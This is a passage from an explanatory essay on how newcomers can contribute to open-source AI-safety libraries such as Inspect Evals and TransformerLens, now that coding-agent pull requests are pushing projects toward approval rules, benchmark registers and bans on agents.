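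Small changes are quicker to review, and so are changes that come with evidence. LLVM's maintainers ask contributors to describe the motivation, the approach, the expected effect and anything they are unsure about. They cite as a good example a pull request that included a formal proof of correctness from a checking tool. The equivalent for a TransformerLens adapter is a table of the differences between its logits and Hugging Face's at 32-bit and 64-bit precision, because the maintainer can then check a few numbers without repeating the investigation.

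Contributors can also pick work that the maintainers already want done. In 2024 Meyer wanted somebody to write a handful of unit tests, and he suggested tests as a good way to start. Answering users' questions and reviewing other people's changes also reduce a maintainer's work, although a beginner's review helps only if the maintainer doesn't have to redo it.

The needs of learners and maintainers can conflict, because a half-understood solution to a hard task is about the most time-consuming thing a maintainer can receive. One way to avoid this is for contributors to work on the hard problem in their own copy of the library and submit their solution only once they can explain every part, or submit just the small piece that others need.

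Newcomers who hope to stay also have reason not to hurry. Ouf and colleagues studied people who reached the core of a project, and found that those who started slowly and sped up later took a median of 21 weeks, while those who started intensively and then slowed down took 51 to 60. The study covers only people who succeeded, so it can't show that a slow start causes success. But newcomers use very little of the maintainers' time while they spend their first weeks reading the code and other people's reviews.

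The last habit is to keep following the project after the merge. If a user reports that the comma fix broke the scoring of "1,5", the person who wrote the fix can probably correct it in ten minutes, while a maintainer would first have to work out what the fix was for.

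## Coding agents and the new limits on who may contribute

Until recently, anyone who sent the comma fix to Inspect Evals had to install the project's tools, find the scorer, write the change and run a benchmark before a maintainer saw anything. A coding agent can now do all of this in minutes from a one-line instruction, and write a tidy description of the change. The maintainer's work hasn't shrunk nearly as much, because someone still has to decide whether the project wants the fix, consider cases like "1,5", and answer users whose scores changed.

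*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) points out that the effort of contributing used to work as a filter. Many people gave up before they submitted anything, so maintainers could treat a stranger's pull request as a sign of interest. Without the filter, maintainers receive more pull requests and learn less from each about the person who sent it.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected complaints from blogs, a Reddit forum and a mailing list for open-source mentors. ("Slop" is low-value AI output, and a DDoS attack shuts down a website by flooding it with requests.) One mentor wrote that patches used to show what had confused a contributor, and that language models now cover up those gaps.

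### How many agent-written changes projects merge

Most research on the subject starts from the dataset in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 GitHub repositories. A subset covers 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars.

Three studies took different samples from that smaller part: *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) and *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026).

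| Sample | Pull requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, in projects with at least 500 stars | 11,048 | 61% merged |
| By Devin, with a review or comment from someone else | 2,252 | 62% merged |
| By GitHub Copilot, with a review or comment from someone else | 2,194 | 68% merged |
| Bug fixes by four of the agents | 3,225 | 46% rejected |

Projects merge most changes made with coding agents, though they merge human ones more often. The fairest comparison in the literature review of *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) is by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same contributors had written themselves for the same projects.

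These figures are weak evidence about newcomers. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), only 1,797 people submitted the 33,596 pull requests, an average of about 19 each, and many of those people probably already worked on the projects. The dataset doesn't distinguish agents that acted alone from agents that a person directed. It is also getting old, since the Copilot pull requests in the table cover 11 weeks from May 2025, before the flood of pull requests that maintainers now complain about.

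The best count of low-quality AI pull requests is by Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. They searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam", and removed false matches by hand. That left 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories. Of these, 13 were opened in September 2025, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May. The monthly count stayed near that level until the data ended in July.

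Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, as expected, since maintainers had already marked them as unwanted. The typical flagged pull request has one commit and changes two files. Gousios and colleagues found the same medians in 166,884 pull requests from before coding agents, when projects merged about 85 per cent. Maintainers therefore can't pick out slop by its size.

The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which appear only once, so this group looks more like newcomers than the people in AIDev do. The true number is certainly higher, because many maintainers delete such pull requests or close them without labelling them. Some of the flagged ones may be clumsy work by beginners who used no AI.

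Hugging Face's Transformers received 454 of them and click, a Python library for command-line programs, received 291, together 42 per cent of the total. Transformers matters more here because TransformerLens 3 runs on its code.

Afroz and colleagues used the records of 294 widely used projects to forecast 2025 from earlier trends, then compared the forecast with what happened. Projects received more pull requests than forecast and merged a smaller share. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18 per cent below the forecast. AI tools reached all these projects at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, and other changes in 2025 may explain part of the drop. If the same drop applied to the earlier example of ten newcomers, about one newcomer in twelve would have to return for the project to break even, up from one in sixteen.

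### What agent-written changes cost to review

A single agent-written change may take only slightly more reviewing than a human-written one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code. A round can take a minute or an hour, so the extra rounds can't be converted into reviewing time.

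A much larger number comes from Faros AI, a company that sells analytics to software teams. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports Faros's finding that the median time a change spent in review rose by 441.5 per cent between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. How much of that time anybody spent reading is unknown, and most of it may be waiting. Changes merged without any review also rose by 31 per cent. The data cover 22,000 developers in organisations that buy analytics, and companies can assign more reviewers, which volunteer projects can't do.

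The bigger burden on volunteers is sorting pull requests. Half of the flagged pull requests that went unmerged in Raskin's sample were closed within about six hours, usually after a single comment or none, so maintainers don't spend long on most of them. But if somebody at Transformers needed ten minutes to recognise and close each one, the 454 took about 76 hours, not counting the same ten minutes spent on each suspected pull request that turned out to be fine.

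Software could help sort pull requests. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) trained models on what is known when a pull request opens. The models predicted very well whether a project would merge it, but could hardly predict how many comments it would attract or how long it would take. How clearly the author had written the text was one of the most useful predictors, but it may not remain so, since agents can easily produce clear text.

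AI code review has had mixed results. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that contributors sent more pull requests in the first months after projects adopted GitHub Copilot's reviewer. Later, they sent fewer than contributors to comparable projects without it, and more of their pull requests failed. The study's explanation is that contributors who expect AI to review their code also use AI to write more of it. Inspect Evals, where a language model writes the first review, could have the same problem.

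Reviewers say they don't reject AI-written code on principle. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries with experience of code review. Respondents wanted a limited change, a reason for it grounded in the project, evidence beyond passing automated checks, an author who responds, and someone responsible for the code after the merge. When judging newcomers, they cared more about behavior in the current review than about reputation. These are stated intentions, and tired maintainers may behave differently.

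### Rules about how contributors use AI

The mildest response is to allow agents with conditions. Hora and Robbes, as summarised by Rahman's team, found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 per cent required human involvement and 51 per cent required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Inspect Evals had a policy of this kind while it still took bug fixes from anyone. Its maintainers encouraged the use of coding agents and said they worked best in a team with a person, but a human had to review and test all the code before submitting it. An agent could open a pull request only as a draft, which the contributor then checked and marked as ready. Contributors also had to write their own replies to human reviewers, because the maintainers didn't want to converse with an unlabelled AI. The project's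 instructions for coding agents require an agent to add its own name to the comment if its user insists that it reply.

One objection to requiring that a person test the code is that maintainers can't see whether anyone did. Among the flagged pull requests in Raskin's sample, only 14 per cent disclosed AI use at the start, although people who follow the rules are less likely to end up in that sample. The rule that contributors must reply in their own words is easier to defend, because it keeps the review a conversation between people and gives contributors a reason to understand the code.

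Transformers went further and asked first-time contributors not to use agents for issues or pull requests at all. The maintainers said they could no longer keep up. Hugging Face also argues more generally that somebody who runs an agent and submits its output is "merely a middleman between the reviewers and the agent", since the reviewers could have run the agent themselves.

This argument is strong when the maintainers already know about the problem, but weaker when an outsider discovers it, as with the one-off bug fixes that had no matching issue. The outsider then contributes knowledge, but could share it just as well in an issue as in a pull request, so the argument supports asking strangers for reports instead of code.

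Experienced contributors to Transformers may still use AI if they disclose it, check every changed line and coordinate with the maintainers first. Newcomers may not use an agent even if they fully understand the code it writes. A returning contributor's earlier work gives maintainers a reasonable basis for trust, but the rule puts the burden on the people with the least standing.

Enforcement is also imprecise, because maintainers often judge a pull request by how it looks. In Raskin's sample, maintainers gave no reason for flagging or closing 439 pull requests, which is about a quarter of them, although the paper says most. For another 117, the only reason given was that the work looked AI-written. A program at Transformers also flags pull requests based on the contributor's profile, for instance when the account is new or has copied unusually many repositories in a day. A keen beginner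 could easily fit that description. Only 4 per cent of contributors protested, which may mean that the maintainers were usually right or that wrongly accused newcomers left.

Some communities forbid AI-generated contributions outright. Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source code, changed its terms this year to ban them. A complete ban is simple to state and treats newcomers and veterans alike. But it is no easier to enforce, and it excludes some good uses. Robles and German mention contributors who use AI to understand unfamiliar code or to express themselves more clearly.

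### Moving new benchmarks out of Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals stopped accepting new benchmark code on 8 May 2026, for reasons that predate coding agents. The project began as a set of examples and had grown to more than 120 evaluations containing over 200 tasks. Its maintainers describe two conflicts that came with this growth.

One conflict was between stable results and easy installation. Suppose one benchmark reproduces its published score only with version 3 of a package, and another needs version 4. A single collection can't install both. If the maintainers require one version, one benchmark breaks, and if they allow any version, scores may change whenever the package does.

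The other conflict was between quality and access. Users wanted benchmarks they could trust, but checking every submission thoroughly discouraged contributors and took more staff time than the project had. The maintainers pointed to Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of computers. Helm's users had shared installation recipes in one repository until it grew too big. Helm then switched to a searchable index of recipes that authors store elsewhere, and Inspect Evals copied the idea.

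The result is the Inspect Evals Register. Authors maintain their benchmarks in their own repositories, and the project's documentation lists them. One broken benchmark can no longer break another, and people can share work without a long review.

This gives users less assurance. When UK AISI announced the collection in 2024, it complained that organisations kept their benchmark code private, which led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review. The register solves the duplication, but most of the peer review is now automatic. The maintainers plan to publish quality information next to each entry so that users can judge for themselves.

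### Approved contributors only

After May, outsiders could still send bug fixes and updates to the existing benchmarks, but by 25 September, when Inspect Evals released *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the maintainers were accepting pull requests only from contributors they had already approved. The 23 November release repeated this restriction. Everyone else may open an issue and upload the logs, the files in which Inspect records every question, answer and score of a run.

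In the notice, the maintainers don't explain why they stopped taking other people's fixes or mention coding agents. They say only that they will use the logs to judge how severe a problem is and what caused it. They may have stopped because they no longer need the fixes. Their instructions for agents already included a routine in which an agent takes a failing test, finds the cause, writes a fix and opens a pull request. For a team with such a routine, an outsider's patch is another thing to check, while a log that shows the benchmark going wrong is useful. The rule also fits a project that was short of reviewers in 2025.

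Asking for issues instead of code wouldn't help much without the logs, because agents can write issues too. The maintainers of cURL, a program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. They stopped in January 2026, after the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. A log is harder to produce than a written issue because somebody has to run the benchmark. People can fake logs, but a library's maintainers can rerun the benchmark to check.

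Other projects have similar restrictions. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. GitHub now lets projects turn off pull requests or limit how many a person without write access can have open at once. The limit seems better for stopping people who send dozens, because newcomers can still submit their first.

The main objection to requiring approval is that newcomers must earn trust before they can contribute, when contributing was how they earned it. Matt Fisher started as a volunteer at Arcadia Impact and became its main senior engineer. If he started today, he would have to get approval before his first fix. Afroz and colleagues worry that projects choose such defences because they take little effort, and then run out of people to replace the maintainers those defences were meant to protect. That may well happen, but the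 rules are only months old, and a shortage would take years to show in the data.

### Agents on the maintainers' side

TransformerLens has taken a different approach. Larson described his tool for drafting adapters with Claude as a first step towards possibly automating adapter writing altogether. He also asked for outside help. He planned to work through the open pull requests within a month and to document adapters well enough that people could write one without knowing the library's internals.

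The project can probably allow this because the verification program checks an adapter with little effort, whether a person or an agent wrote it, while checking a benchmark takes a lot of work. But if drafting an adapter becomes a single command, the middleman argument applies here too, because Larson could run the command himself for every popular architecture. Contributors would be left with the instructive exceptions, such as ERNIE's rotary embedding, and beginners may no longer get easy adapters to start with.

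The SAELens maintainers publish instructions for agents, so they presumably expect contributors to use agents. The Inspect framework doesn't necessarily share Inspect Evals' approval rule. Newcomers to nnsight would have to ask for a beginner task, because none were labelled. It makes sense to read the contributing guide and write to a maintainer before starting on any of these libraries, since Inspect Evals changed its rules twice in less than five months.

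### Whether the newcomer's way in has closed

In open source generally, Raskin's team found flagged pull requests in fewer than 1% of the repositories they searched, and most of the 1,000 most-starred projects had no AI policy when Hora and Robbes looked. Flagged pull requests and AI policies are probably both more common now.

The loss to AI safety is larger than one library out of five suggests, because Inspect Evals had the best-organised process for bringing in new contributors. Its maintainers ran volunteer cohorts and gave outsiders quick human reviews. Anthony Duong told Arcadia Impact that maintainers had reviewed five of his six pull requests within three business days and that their suggestions had helped him learn. Another contributor said reviews usually came within 24 hours. Arcadia Impact collected these statements for a funding appeal, so they are unlikely to include unhappy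 contributors, but the quick reviews did happen, and nothing has replaced them for people without approval.

The remaining ways in differ in who looks at the work and in what the contributor has to show for it.

| Route | Who checks it | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report with logs | Maintainers | A public issue, often with the fix under another name |
| Benchmark in the register | Automated checks and Claude | A listing that points to the author's repository |
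| Adapter for TransformerLens | The verification program and a maintainer | A merged change |
| Separate package | Its users, if it has any | The package |
| Documentation | A maintainer, briefly | A small merged change |
| Fix to Transformers | A maintainer, unless it looks agent-written | A merged change in a much larger library |

### Reports and upstream fixes

A good report for Inspect Evals would now include a log in which the model answers "1,000", the target is "1000", and the scorer marks the answer wrong. A count of the affected questions in the run would also help, since the maintainers want to know how severe the bug is. Someone who finds that the scorer marks 30 of 1,000 correct answers wrong for this reason has shown that scores are about 3 per cent too low, and has done most of the research needed for a fix without writing one.

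Hugging Face's maintainers ask much the same of people who want to be more useful than an agent. They want contributors to reproduce the problem first, because users often misdiagnose their own bugs and agents tend to accept the misdiagnosis. They also value knowing which change introduced the bug. The standard tool, git bisect, finds it by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a good version and a bad one, so searching 1,000 changes takes about ten tests. It is also useful to check whether related models have the same bug, since agents often fix one model in a way that makes it differ from the rest.

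For someone who works on adapters, Transformers is the natural place to contribute upstream fixes, which are fixes to software that a library depends on. If a model's output in the bridge matches Hugging Face's but differs from what the model's developers published, the bug may be in Hugging Face's code. Fixing it there helps every tool that uses that code. The contributor should open an issue, wait for approval, keep the change as small as possible and, the first time, write it without an agent. Reviews may be slow, but many more employers will recognise a merged change in Transformers.

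Employers tend to overlook reports, and a contributor who files them may never get comments on code. Filing several careful reports is still probably the best way to become an approved contributor at Inspect Evals. The maintainers don't say in the notice how they choose people, but the UK AISI package page invites expressions of interest.

Fixing documentation is a harder way to start contributing than it used to be. The Transformers guide welcomes corrections to the documentation, including typos, but elsewhere it tells people to bundle small corrections and not to send a pull request for a single typo. It is still worth sending a missing explanation written by someone who has just struggled without it. Few reviewers will have much to say about it, though, so the contributor will learn less than from fixing code.

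### Registering a benchmark

A person who ports a benchmark can still put it in front of the same users. The Inspect Evals guide to the register requires a repository that others can install as a package, with Inspect among its dependencies and tasks marked in Inspect's standard way. The author then fills in a short file with a title, a description, the results of a run and the exact commit to list. Because the commit is pinned, users get the version the author vouched for even if the code changes later.

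Simple programs check that a submission's file has the right format, that the repository is public, that the commit exists and that the name isn't taken. Claude then reads the code to check that each task exists and has a dataset and a scorer, that the description matches what the code does, and that the code doesn't steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency or run a model's code outside a sandbox. An author who thinks Claude got it wrong can appeal to the maintainers.

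A port with serious mistakes could pass all of this. If its dataset code shifted every correct answer by one letter, the task would still exist, run and roughly match its description, but the scores would be useless. Under the old rules, a reviewer might have caught the mistake when the results didn't match the paper. Authors now have to check this themselves or find someone to help, as the cohort partners helped each other. Generality Labs, which maintains Inspect Evals, offers a template with the old checklist and instructions that an agent can follow.

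It is also slightly unclear how an unapproved person should submit. The guide describes a pull request, but the background page suggests submitting through an issue, which looks safer under the approval rule.

In return, the author chooses the benchmark, remains its named maintainer and doesn't have to wait for anyone's roadmap. They also have to repair the benchmark when a dependency changes, which gives them some of the maintenance experience that one-off contributors miss. An employer who wants to judge the work will have to read the repository, though, because a listing shows only that the code exists and passed the automated checks.

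### Smaller projects

Extensions and younger tools are more open to outside contributors. Inspect WandB connects Inspect to the experiment-tracking service Weights & Biases. Its developers call it a young project and say they are very open to requests and pull requests for features or bug fixes. LM Evaluation Harness is an older and much larger evaluation library. Its maintainers also welcome contributions, and ask first-time contributors to sign an agreement about the rights to their code.

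Small projects have fewer users, so a merged change is less visible, and their maintainers may abandon them. But a newcomer is more likely to deal directly with the person who designed the software, who may still have time to explain why a change is wrong. Someone who wants to learn from review should probably choose a project first by how much attention a maintainer can give a newcomer, and only then by how well known it is.
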